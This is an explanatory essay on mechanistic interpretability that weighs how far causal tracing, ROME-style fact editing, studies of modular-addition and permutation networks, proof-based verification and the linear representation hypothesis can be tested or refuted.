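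Each layer of a transformer has attention heads and a feed-forward module, a small network that processes each position separately. Meng and colleagues claim that feed-forward modules in the middle layers store facts about a subject and retrieve them when the model processes the last token of the subject's name. In their account, attention in later layers then copies the retrieved information to the end of the prompt. The claim specifies a kind of component, a range of layers and a token position, and it could be wrong about any of them.

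### Causal tracing

The evidence came from causal tracing, a form of activation patching that uses three runs:

1. **Clean run.** Run the model on the prompt and record every activation and the probability of the right answer, "Seattle".
2. **Corrupted run.** Add random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens and run the model again. It can no longer tell which building the prompt is about, so the probability of "Seattle" falls.
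3. **Restored run.** Keep the noise, but put back one activation from the clean run, at one layer and one token position, and let the later layers compute as usual.

The effect of that activation is the probability of "Seattle" in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. Repeating the third step for every layer and position shows where restoring an activation makes "Seattle" more likely.

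Meng and colleagues averaged these maps over 1,000 factual statements that GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, completes correctly. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the vector at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points, though an appendix implies about 6.5. Restoring feed-forward outputs at the same token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6.

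These last two figures come from restoring ten consecutive layers at once, because restoring a single module generally had a negligible effect. The method therefore supports claims about a range of layers better than claims about any one layer. The claim about position also had exceptions. For example, when the model named the maker of Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows", not "Player".

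Meng and colleagues also held the feed-forward modules at the subject's last token in their corrupted state. Restoring vectors in the lowest layers then no longer helped, but restoring them in higher layers still did. This suggests that the feed-forward modules between those layers do something necessary with the subject's name. Holding attention in its corrupted state did not produce this pattern.

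### Writing a new fact into the weights

Causal tracing changes activations, so it can't directly show which weights hold a fact. Meng and colleagues therefore built ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which rewrites one fact by changing one feed-forward module. They treat the module's second weight matrix, *W*, as a memory. Its input is a key **k** that identifies the subject, and its output is a value **v** that contains facts about the subject. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME needs a key **k**\* for the Space Needle and a value **v**\* that leads to "Paris". It then replaces *W* with

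*Ŵ* = *W* + **Λ**(*C*⁻¹**k**\*)ᵀ, where **Λ** = (**v**\* − *W***k**\*) / ((*C*⁻¹**k**\*)ᵀ**k**\*)

The matrix *C* summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text. Multiplying *Ŵ* by **k**\* gives exactly **v**\*. For any other key **k**, the output changes by **Λ** times (*C*⁻¹**k**\*)ᵀ**k**, and the formula keeps these changes as small as possible on average. The key **k**\* is the module's average activation when the subject's name follows various short texts. The value **v**\* is a vector, found by search, that makes the model answer "Paris" when the module outputs it.

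On GPT-2 XL, ROME made the new answer more probable than the old one in 100 per cent of tests, and in 96.4 per cent when the researchers rephrased the prompt. The model preferred the true answer for 75.4 per cent of prompts about similar subjects, compared with 78.1 per cent before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also made the new answer more probable in every test, but the model then preferred the true answer for only 40.4 per cent of prompts about similar subjects.

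Meng and colleagues then tried ROME at different layers and token positions. Edits worked best at the subject's last token, and edits in middle layers carried over best to rephrased prompts, with a peak at layer 18. The experiment could have come out differently, and they took the result as evidence that they understood where and how the model stores facts.

### What "stored" could mean

Whether editing tests the claim depends on what "the model stores this fact here" means. There are at least four readings.

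| Meaning of "stored here" | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Activations here carry the fact | Restoring them brings back the answer | The answer does not return |
| Weights here could hold the fact | Some edit here changes the answer | No edit here works, however long researchers search |
| Weights here hold this fact and those elsewhere don't | Edits to this fact work best here | Edits elsewhere work as well |
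| Other parts of the model rely on these weights for the fact | After an edit here, the old answer is gone however one asks | The old answer returns in another format |

The second reading is the hardest to refute because it requires only that a suitable edit exist. It's also close to a conjecture by Meng and colleagues that a model could store any fact equally well in any of the middle feed-forward modules. If so, edits should work throughout the middle layers, wherever the model keeps the fact. But many people would take "stored here" in the third sense and expect editing to work best where tracing finds the fact.

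### Testing the layers fact by fact

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested that expectation. Meng and colleagues had compared averages over many facts, which can match even if tracing doesn't show where to edit any particular fact. Hase and colleagues therefore traced and edited 652 facts individually in GPT-J, a 28-layer model. Many facts had their largest tracing effects outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and its successor MEMIT edit.

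They measured both quantities as fractions of the greatest possible change:

tracing effect = (P_restored − P_corrupted) / (P_clean − P_corrupted)

rewrite score = (P_after − P_before) / (1 − P_before)

The first formula uses the probability of the true answer, and the second uses the probability of the false answer the edit is meant to produce. For the Space Needle, GPT-J gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run. If restoring some activations raised that probability from 0.001 to 0.462, their tracing effect would be 0.5.

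If edits work best at the layers where tracing locates the fact, the tracing effect and the rewrite score should rise together. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, their correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of edited layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 per cent.

ROME's average rewrite score was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, so the 94.7 per cent must mostly reflect failures at the last layer, and there was little left for tracing to explain. However, Hase and colleagues found much the same with measures that had more room to vary. The layer explained only 27.9 per cent of the variance in how well ROME's edits carried over to rephrased prompts, and tracing added 2.4 points. Because a fact may be spread so widely that every layer holds part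 of it, they also repeated the analysis on 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. Tracing still added only 0.2 points.

They also tried other kinds of edit, in case replacing a fact was the wrong test. Their example is a prompt asking for the location of the Autonomous University of Madrid. The last column gives the largest improvement from tracing with any of four editing methods.

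| Editing problem | Aim | Variance explained by adding tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Make the model answer "Sweden" | 0.2 points |
| Tracing reversal | Make it give the answer it gave in the corrupted run | 1.5 points |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" less probable | 0.3 points |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more probable | 1.1 points |
| Fact forcing | Make it answer "Spain" despite noise in the subject | 3.2 points |

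The fact erasure result is the most damaging to the third reading. If only certain weights hold a fact, changing those weights should be the best way to remove it. Tracing helped most with fact forcing, which resembles the tracing experiment, but even there it predicted poorly which layer to edit.

### Did the claim about location fail?

Hase and colleagues reject the assumption that the best place to edit a fact is where the model stores it, but they do not reject the location claim itself. They still think tracing reveals where activations carry factual information, and they credit it with identifying the subject's last token as important. ROME does work better on average at that token than at others. Their result is about layers, so it does not challenge the part of the claim about tokens.

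The remaining claim could still fail, since restoring the activations might not bring back the answer. But it is only about activations, while the original claim was also about weights. To explain why edits work in so many layers, Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and only some happen to do so. This resembles the conjecture by Meng and colleagues and has the same weakness, because it describes what layers could do. Hase and colleagues admit it would be surprising, citing a 2021 paper for the finding that arbitrarily rearranging a transformer's layers does great damage. But Meng and colleagues cite the same paper for the finding that exchanging layers makes little difference.

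A third response is that successful editing was never good evidence of location. This protects the location claim from Hase and colleagues' result, but it also weakens the case for the claim, because Meng and colleagues had used successful edits to support it. If an edit can succeed where the model doesn't store the fact, ROME's success at layer 18 is much weaker evidence of storage there than it seemed.

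*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains how this can happen. Suppose a module has two neurons. The first is 0 for the Eiffel Tower and 2 for the Colosseum, but has no effect on later layers. The second is 0 for both, but would make the model answer "Rome" if it became active. Replacing the Eiffel Tower's activations (0, 0) with the Colosseum's (2, 0) doesn't change the answer. If a researcher instead swaps only the component along the direction (1, 1)/√2, which is 0 for the Eiffel Tower and √2 for the Colosseum, (0, 0) becomes (1, 1). This activates the second neuron, so the model answers "Rome", even though that neuron is normally 0 for both buildings.

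Makelov and colleagues found directions like this in GPT-2 XL. Swapping activity along them changed the model's answers, but swapping the module's entire activation had a negligible effect. They also showed that in many middle layers a ROME edit is approximately equivalent to an intervention along a single direction. An edit could therefore work by activating a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, though this doesn't show that every successful edit works this way.

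*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) found a similar problem with truthfulness. Earlier work had used probes to pick 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads, then edited those heads to make the model's answers more truthful. With the original editing method, editing these heads worked much better than editing random ones. Wang and Veitch then trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads, and editing random sets often worked as well as editing the chosen ones. Of 24 single heads picked at random, five could be edited to match the effect of fine-tuning the whole model. ROME also searches for a value that produces the desired answer, so its success needs the same comparison with edits at other locations.

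Location may still matter for a more demanding kind of edit. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) compared edits to components chosen by their effect on the output, as in causal tracing, with edits to feed-forward modules that appear to look up the fact. For facts about athletes, the researchers chose modules in the layers where a probe rapidly became more accurate at reading an athlete's sport from the activations. Edits based on tracing often did no better than updating the whole model. Edits to the lookup modules held up better when the researchers asked multiple-choice questions, or retrained the model on half of the edited facts and tested it on the others. This supports a version of the fourth reading that the comparison with edits of the same size elsewhere could have refuted.

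### Predictions about the mechanism

In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024), Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues suspect that the problem started with an incomplete hypothesis. Researchers can find a component that carries facts without knowing what operation it performs. If they guess wrong, their edits may not behave as expected, even when they edit the right component.

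As an example of a fuller account, they describe an algorithm that raises the scores of attributes linked to the subject, the relation or both, combines these scores, and outputs the highest. "Space Needle" might favour "Seattle" and "tower", while "is in the city of" favours the names of cities, so "Seattle" wins. They then propose that middle feed-forward modules carry out the subject's part of this at the subject's tokens, and derive two predictions:

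- One or more vectors in a module's first weight matrix will respond strongly to the subject's tokens.
- The corresponding vectors in the second matrix will promote attributes related to that subject.

The first prediction alone is easy to satisfy because some of a module's thousands of vectors would probably qualify by chance, as with selective neurons. The second is riskier because those same vectors must also have a specific effect on the output. Vilas and colleagues add that the predictions should at least differ from those for an untrained model, and that researchers should check whether a rival mechanism predicts the same thing. They also want the account to distinguish a model that never learned a fact from one that fails to retrieve it because of the prompt's wording.

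The proposal does not require editing to work best in any particular layer. A researcher could refute it by finding that vectors that respond to "Space Needle" promote unrelated words, or promote related words no more often than vectors in an untrained model do.

### Location and editing in 2026

Studies increasingly treat where a model recalls a fact and where to edit it as separate questions. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* already did so in 2024. This follow-up applied ROME to a different type of language model and measured how well the edits worked at each layer, partly because of Hase and colleagues' result.

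*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares tracing effects with editing success in models that generate text by filling in masked tokens. Across layers, the correlation between the two was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, because edits to Dream still worked well in later layers where tracing effects had declined. Two other methods of locating facts agreed with tracing in both models, so the mismatch in Dream probably isn't due to an error peculiar to tracing. The LLaDA result is compatible with the findings of Hase and colleagues, who asked whether tracing predicts editing success for individual facts within a layer rather than across layers.

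The layer that tracing identifies also depends on the prompt's wording. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that tracing placed the fact of the Eiffel Tower's location at layer 16 for one prompt, but at layers 12 and 20 for two rephrasings. The results tended to fall in a similar region, which fits a claim about a range of layers but not one about a single layer. For general rules, *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that tracing peaked in earlier layers for a rule's formula and description than for specific instances. A claim about where a model stores a rule therefore has to specify which form of the rule it covers.

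Some researchers still use tracing to decide where to edit. *Moir* (2026) selects a range of layers with the largest tracing effects in each of six models and interprets the pattern as "highly localized factual storage", although it also says that these weights do not store facts in isolation. Successful edits in those layers would confirm that interpretation only if similar edits did worse in other layers.

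## Modular addition: an algorithm stated as equations

The claims about fact storage identify where something happens but not what the components there compute. For modular addition, a small task, researchers have written the whole computation as equations, which imply particular patterns in the weights and activations at every stage. The task is to take two whole numbers *a* and *b* smaller than *p* and output the remainder after dividing *a* + *b* by *p*. On a clock, where *p* is 12, 10 + 3 gives 1.

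In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on this task with *p* = 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon memorised these pairs, but only began to answer the others correctly after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delayed improvement called grokking. Nanda and colleagues then worked out from the weights how the network performs the addition.

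### Adding by rotating

Imagine the numbers from 0 to *p* − 1 spaced evenly around a circle. Adding *b* means moving *b* steps round the circle, and anyone who passes *p* − 1 is back at 0, so the remainder takes care of itself. According to Nanda and colleagues, the network does this on several circles at once. Each circle has a frequency *k*, which is the number of times the sequence from 0 to *p* − 1 winds round it. With *w* = 2π*k*/*p*, the steps for one circle are:

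1. Convert the inputs into cos(*wa*), sin(*wa*), cos(*wb*) and sin(*wb*).
2. Combine them using two trigonometric identities:
   cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)
   sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)
3. For every possible answer *c*, compute
   cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*)

The network's score for *c* is a weighted sum of these last cosines over all the circles. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is a whole number of turns, which happens when *c* is the right answer.

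Take *p* = 7, *a* = 5 and *b* = 4, so the right answer is 2. At frequency 1, step 1 gives cosines of −0.22 and −0.90 and sines of −0.97 and −0.43. Step 2 gives a cosine of −0.22 and a sine of 0.97, which is exactly where the number 2 sits on the circle. Step 3 gives these scores:

| Possible answer *c* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
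| Frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

One frequency is enough to give the right answer the highest score, but adding the second widens its lead from 0.38 to 1.60. With 113 numbers on the circle, the extra frequencies matter more. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right one. At frequency 35 the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the two scores rules it out.

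### What the equations rule out

Nanda and colleagues focused on a network that used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If the network follows the algorithm, these five frequencies should appear at every stage.

| Part of the network | What the algorithm implies | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Input weights | Cosines and sines at a few frequencies | 6 of 56 frequencies have a noticeable size, and later stages use 5 of them |
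| Weights from neurons to output | One cosine and one sine per frequency, so ten directions | What these ten leave out is less than 0.55% of the total size |
| Activations along those directions | Multiples of cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) or sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) | 93 to 98% of variance explained |
| Output scores | Weighted sums of cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) | 95% of variance explained |

The algorithm also implies that the network needs these frequencies and no others. When Nanda and colleagues removed the ten directions from the neurons' activations, the loss rose from 0.00000024 to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability. When they removed every other frequency from the output scores, the loss fell by 70 per cent.

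These predictions were risky because a network that had memorised its answers would probably need many frequencies, and deleting most of them would ruin its performance. The equations don't specify which frequencies a network will use or how many. Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, each used three or four frequencies, but not the same ones, so Nanda and colleagues had to read the frequencies off each network before testing it. In Popper's terms, every adjustable quantity makes a hypothesis harder to refute, but the effect is small here because five frequencies and five weights have to account for more than 1.4 million output scores.

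The 70 per cent improvement is small in absolute terms. A loss of 0.00000024 means that the network already gives the right answer a probability of about 0.9999998. Removing a connection that bypasses the neurons nearly quadrupled this loss, and Nanda and colleagues reasonably treated that change as too small to matter. By the same standard, the improvement shows only that the other frequencies are unnecessary.

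Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, also object that Nanda and colleagues mostly checked the steps one at a time, because small errors can accumulate across steps. If each of ten steps is right on 95 per cent of inputs, the whole explanation could be wrong on up to half of them. Palumbo and colleagues therefore also require that the first two steps together match the network, then the first three, and so on. They report that the explanation of the modular addition network passed these stricter checks.

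Nanda and colleagues also measured how much the network relied on its final five frequencies throughout training. This reliance grew between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while performance on new pairs stayed poor, so the rotation method was forming long before the network's answers to new pairs improved. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) used a similar ablation on small models trained on modular addition and subtraction in several synthetic languages, and found that five frequencies were both sufficient and necessary.

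### The Clock and the Pizza

Nanda and colleagues reported variants of this algorithm in all the networks they trained on the task. The second step requires multiplying a quantity that depends on *a* by one that depends on *b*. Attention can do this because it multiplies what it copies from each position by a weight that depends on the input. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) examined what happens without input-dependent weights by training two transformers with *p* = 59, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention weights.

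Both networks arranged the numbers on circles and learned the task. The one with ordinary attention appeared to use the algorithm above, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. The other used a method they call the Pizza, which averages the positions of *a* and *b* on the circle to get a point inside it. The midpoints of all pairs with the same answer lie on the same line through the centre, so the line identifies the answer. Finding the line requires only absolute values, which ordinary neurons can easily compute.

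The two methods produce different scores:

Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. With *p* = 7 and frequency 1, the sums 1 + 1, 5 + 4, 2 + 0 and 6 + 3 all equal 2 modulo 7. The Clock gives that answer a score of 1 each time, while the Pizza gives it 1, 0.90, 0.62 and 0.22. If *a* and *b* are almost opposite each other on the circle, their midpoint is close to the centre and the line is hard to identify.

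So the Pizza requires the right answer's score to depend on the difference between *a* and *b*, which the Clock rules out. Zhong and colleagues measured this on a scale from 0, where the score depends only on that difference, to 1, where the difference is irrelevant. The result was 0.85 for the network with ordinary attention and 0.17 for the one with fixed attention. The Clock also implies that small changes to the two inputs should generally affect the output differently. The similarity between the effects was 99 per cent in the network with fixed attention and 33 per cent in the other.

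Zhong and colleagues then kept only one circle at a time in the network with fixed attention. The Pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variance in the network's scores, and the Clock formula explained 75 per cent. A researcher who knew only the Clock could have taken the 75 per cent as evidence that the network "mostly" uses it. The claim that the network represents numbers on circles is true of both networks, so testing it could not have distinguished them.

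The Clock did not fully match the other network either. With only one circle left, the correct answer's score varied with *a* + *b*, which the formula does not predict. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the last step becomes unreliable when the other circles are missing.

To find out when each algorithm appears, Zhong and colleagues trained many transformers with attention ranging from fixed to ordinary. The algorithm changed from Pizza to Clock as attention became stronger, and wider networks needed stronger attention for this change to occur. This narrows the original claim without making it vague, because a researcher sets the width and attention strength before training and can predict the algorithm from them. But the two algorithms don't account for every network. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers, and between 6 and 12 per cent of those with two to four layers, passed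 a strict test for circular representations. Some of the others placed numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for later work.

### Two explanations of the same network

Modular addition is a group operation, and so is the composition of permutations. Five objects can be rearranged in 120 ways, and performing one rearrangement after another always gives one of the same 120. A network can learn to predict the result from the two rearrangements.

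*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed that networks combine permutations with a generalised version of the rotation algorithm. A rotation can be written as a matrix, a small table of numbers, and multiplying two such matrices combines the rotations. Permutations can also be written as matrices that multiply in this way. In this account, the network converts the permutations *x* and *y* into matrices and multiplies them. It then scores each possible answer *z* by multiplying the result by the inverse of *z*'s matrix and adding up the numbers on the diagonal. For a rotation by an angle θ, this sum is 2 cos θ, which gives the cosines in the modular addition algorithm.

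Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the same experiment and came to a different conclusion. They found that almost every neuron sorts permutations into a few sets, called cosets, and gives all the members of a set nearly the same value. Suppose the first rearrangement moves object 5 to place *j*, and the second moves whatever is in place *i* to place 1. Object 5 ends up in place 1 only if *i* = *j*. A neuron can test this by adding two numbers:

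| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value for *i* | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Value for *j* | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The sum is zero only when *i* and *j* match. Neurons replace negative sums with zero, so the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed to detect mismatches that make the first neuron's sum negative. Repeating the test for each of the five objects and five places is enough to identify the permutation.

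Stander and colleagues write that even in such a simple setting, it is "incredibly difficult" to do this research and be confident about the conclusions. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, examined the same kind of network and found that both observations were correct. The neurons' values came from the matrices Chughtai and colleagues described and were also constant on cosets.

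The disagreement persisted because both accounts were precise about single neurons but much less precise about how the neurons work together. Chughtai and colleagues did not explain how the neurons multiply the matrices. Stander and colleagues' account allows many sets of weights that sum to zero in the right cases, including some that would make the network perform badly. An observation about one neuron could therefore fit both accounts.

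Stander and colleagues had also tested their coset account by intervening on the network. Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on a network that the account could not fit, and the results went in the same direction. By Mayo's standard, the interventions were not a severe test, since a false account could pass them.

### Explanations as proofs

Wu and colleagues wanted a test that would be hard to pass with a vague explanation. They used a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) to turn an explanation into a proof that the network's accuracy is at least a certain figure. Running the network on every input proves its exact accuracy, but this takes a long time and requires no understanding of how the network works. A good explanation should allow a much shorter proof that guarantees almost as high an accuracy.

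In the version that Wu and colleagues used, a program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. It calculates how far the right answer's score leads the others in that network, and how much the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. If the right answer leads by 10 points and the difference can't exceed 6, the real network must be correct on that input. If the difference could be as much as 12, the real network may still be right, but the program can't guarantee it. The guaranteed accuracy is the share of inputs on which the lead is larger than the largest possible difference.

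The program doesn't assume the explanation is true, so a false explanation can't raise the guaranteed accuracy above the true accuracy. But in causal scrubbing, a false hypothesis can make the network seem better than it is.

Gross and colleagues developed the method on a simpler task, finding the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no layer of neurons. Their explanation was that the head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and copies what it attends to.

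| Proof | Approximate number of calculations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Use part of the explanation | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one technique for adding up errors | 2 million | 34.9% |

A single number is therefore not enough to judge an explanation, just as a causal scrubbing score means little without the number of swaps. Gross and colleagues found that, among proofs of the same length, the guarantee was higher for networks that more closely matched the simplified description.

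The last two rows show that the guarantee also depends on the skill of whoever writes the proof. Where the explanation is incomplete, the proof must assume the worst case. For example, small errors in several parts of a network may cancel out in practice, but unless the explanation shows why, the proof must allow for all of them adding up. Gross and colleagues found that this could reduce a guarantee to nearly zero even though the actual errors were small, and they consider it a major obstacle.

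Wu and colleagues applied the method to 100 networks trained on permutations of five objects. The proof based on cosets gave a lower bound on accuracy of 0 per cent for all of them. Chughtai and colleagues' account did not yield a useful guarantee either. Wu and colleagues' own account adds that the matrices rearrange a fixed set of points, for instance five evenly spaced points in four dimensions, and that the network has neurons for every pair of these points. An idealised network of this kind treats all pairs of permutations alike, so checking one pair covers all 14,400.

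The proofs based on this account took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every input. They guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of the networks and gave no guarantee for about half. When Wu and colleagues inspected the failures, they found that 45 networks did not fit the account, for example because they lacked neurons for some pairs of points. They narrowed their claim after seeing these results and now say they understand only about half of the networks, but anyone can check a new network's weights for the same defects before attempting a proof.

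The account also explains why networks learn one kind of matrix far more often than another of the same size, which had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. According to Wu and colleagues, the common kind needs at least 25 neurons and the rare kind at least 100. Ranking all the kinds of matrix by how often networks learn them gives the same order as ranking them by the size of the smallest possible set of points, though Wu and colleagues knew the order before they proposed this explanation.

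A guarantee close to the true accuracy is strong evidence that the explanation describes the network well, although another explanation might do equally well, as Méloux and colleagues found with XOR. A guarantee of zero is only weak evidence against the explanation, because the proof may have given too loose a bound. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this applies to their own treatment of the coset account. They argue that interventions, by contrast, can refute an explanation but often do little to confirm it.

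### Broader claims since 2025

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken et al., 2025) proposes an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem as a description that covers both the Clock and the Pizza. By the exact theorem, a number from 0 to 14 can be identified from its remainders after division by 3 and by 5. If the remainders are 2 and 4, for example, the number must be 14. When *p* is prime, the numbers can't be divided into equal sets like this, so the paper describes neurons that respond to approximate cosets, which can narrow down the answer in a similar way.

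This resembles Popper's move from circles to ellipses. If the Clock and the Pizza are both special cases of the abstract algorithm, any network that doesn't fit the abstract algorithm fits neither of them, but the score pattern that distinguishes the two can't refute the abstract algorithm. The broader claim may well be true of more networks, but it provides less information about each one. A researcher who wants to predict the scores for 6 + 3 still needs to know which version the network uses.

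Other papers study why training produces these patterns. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) reports that in two-layer networks each neuron settled on a single frequency in every training run. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a neuron need not settle on a single frequency when it is the only one in the network. The counterexample refutes the claim that training on modular addition always produces single frequencies, but it does not refute the claim about wide networks. An earlier theorem on how the patterns emerge already required at least 4(*p* − 1) neurons.

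*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026), which examines networks that generate an image of the answer, argues that periodic activations somewhere in the network are not enough evidence for the rotation account. The identities also require products of a term from *a* and a term from *b*. The study found the separate terms in the attention layer and the products in the feed-forward layer, as the identities predict.

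### Addition in language models

Language models learn to add from ordinary text, and researchers have proposed similar equations for them. *Close enough?* (2026) reviews this work and reports that Kantamneni and Tegmark found that language models represent numbers on a helix. A number's position around the helix can encode a remainder, such as the last digit, and its position along the axis can encode size. To add *a* and *b*, the model constructs the representation of *a* + *b* from those of *a* and *b*. Nikankin and colleagues proposed in 2024 that models instead rely on a "bag of heuristics", many simple rules that each apply to some sums and together favour the right answer.

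The two accounts are harder to tell apart than they seem, because some neurons fit both. For example, a neuron that activates whenever the answer ends in 3 follows a simple rule, so it could belong to a bag of heuristics. Its activation also repeats every ten numbers, so it could equally be part of a circle.

The helix and heuristics accounts differ more in their predictions about interventions. If a model adds by combining circles, rotating the circle for *a* by a tenth of a turn should raise the answer's last digit by one (or change 9 to 0), whatever the value of *b*. An effect on only a few scattered sums would count against the helix. If the model relies on separate rules, removing one should reduce accuracy only on the sums it covers. That prediction requires a list of the rules and the sums each one covers. Without that list, the heuristics account can't be falsified, since even a memorised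 table of answers is a collection of rules.

A hypothesis about how a network adds can also be tested against the network's mistakes. *Close enough?* describes a model of addition in which noise sometimes disturbs the signal for carrying a digit, so wrong sums of ten-digit numbers tend to be off by one. The hypothesis that a network uses unspecified heuristics does not predict this pattern.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B reasons in two steps about things that repeat, such as days, months and hours. To find the month two months after November, for instance, it adds 11 and 2 to get 13, using circles suited to ordinary decimal addition, and then converts 13 to January. Results from small networks might have suggested that it uses a circle with seven positions for days and another with twelve for months. The study traced the addition to 28 neurons that write to circles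 of different periods. This supports a trigonometric account of the sum but not a one-step Clock for each kind of cycle. The study leaves open whether other models work the same way.

How a model splits numbers into tokens also affects how it represents them. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) trained models on addition from scratch. When numbers took up several tokens, the models had to compute remainders modulo 1,000 and developed circular representations. When each number was a single token, the representation depended on the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training. The study also found that a model's number representations can contain strong periodic components without making numbers with different remainders easy to separate. Earlier studies reported the periodic components without checking for this separation, so their evidence does not establish that the model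 has the remainders in a usable form.

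## The linear representation hypothesis: a general claim narrowed and redefined

The linear representation hypothesis holds that neural networks in general represent properties of their input as directions in activation space. This claim is far broader than the equations for modular addition, which describe how particular small networks do one task. Researchers rely on something like the hypothesis whenever they train a sparse autoencoder or rotate a layer's activations to look for a variable. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) stated it in the form that the later debate took up.

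### The formula and its missing definition

Elhage and colleagues divide the hypothesis into two properties. Decomposability means that a researcher can describe a layer's activations in terms of features that make sense independently of one another. Linearity means that each feature has a direction, and that the activation vector **h** is a weighted sum of these directions:

**h** = *x*₁**w**₁ + *x*₂**w**₂ + …

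Here **w**₁ is the direction of one feature and *x*₁ is how strongly that feature is present. Suppose a layer has two neurons, with the direction (1, 0) for "red" and (0.6, 0.8) for "round". A picture with a redness of 2 and a roundness of 1 should produce the activations (2.6, 0.8), and any other result would refute the claim.

The prediction is exact because the example specifies the features, their directions and their values. If these are left unspecified, the formula fits every activation vector. For instance, one can treat each neuron as a feature and write (2.6, 0.8) as 2.6 times (1, 0) plus 0.8 times (0, 1). Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that whether a representation is linear "depends on what you consider to be the features", and that one can view even deliberately non-linear representations as linear ones with more exotic features.

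*Toy Models of Superposition* considers three definitions of a feature. The first, any function of the input, would include arbitrary mixtures. The second, any property that people understand, would exclude anything a protein-folding model may have learned about chemistry that nobody has noticed yet. The paper's working definition is the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though it calls this slightly circular and doesn't commit to it. This definition is also hard to test, because anyone who fails to find the neuron can say that the network wasn't large enough.

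Elhage and colleagues avoid the difficulty in their experiments by using artificial data, in which they chose the features themselves. They trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When all five were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90 per cent of the time, it kept all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon. So superposition can happen, though Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear what would carry over to real networks. They hypothesised that decomposability and linearity are "widespread" in real networks, but didn't specify how many exceptions there may be.

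### Some features, or all of them

Lewis Smith, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, complained in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024) that people often state the hypothesis vaguely. Smith distinguished a weak version, in which "some or many" of the features a network uses are directions, from a strong version, in which "all (or the vast majority of)" them are.

With the word "some", the weak version claims only that certain directions exist, so failed searches can't refute it. Using "many" would make it easier to refute if a number were given. Smith called the weak version well supported. When some readers seemed unconvinced, he explained that he meant people can often find uncontroversial examples, and he conceded that one might call his original wording a leap from that.

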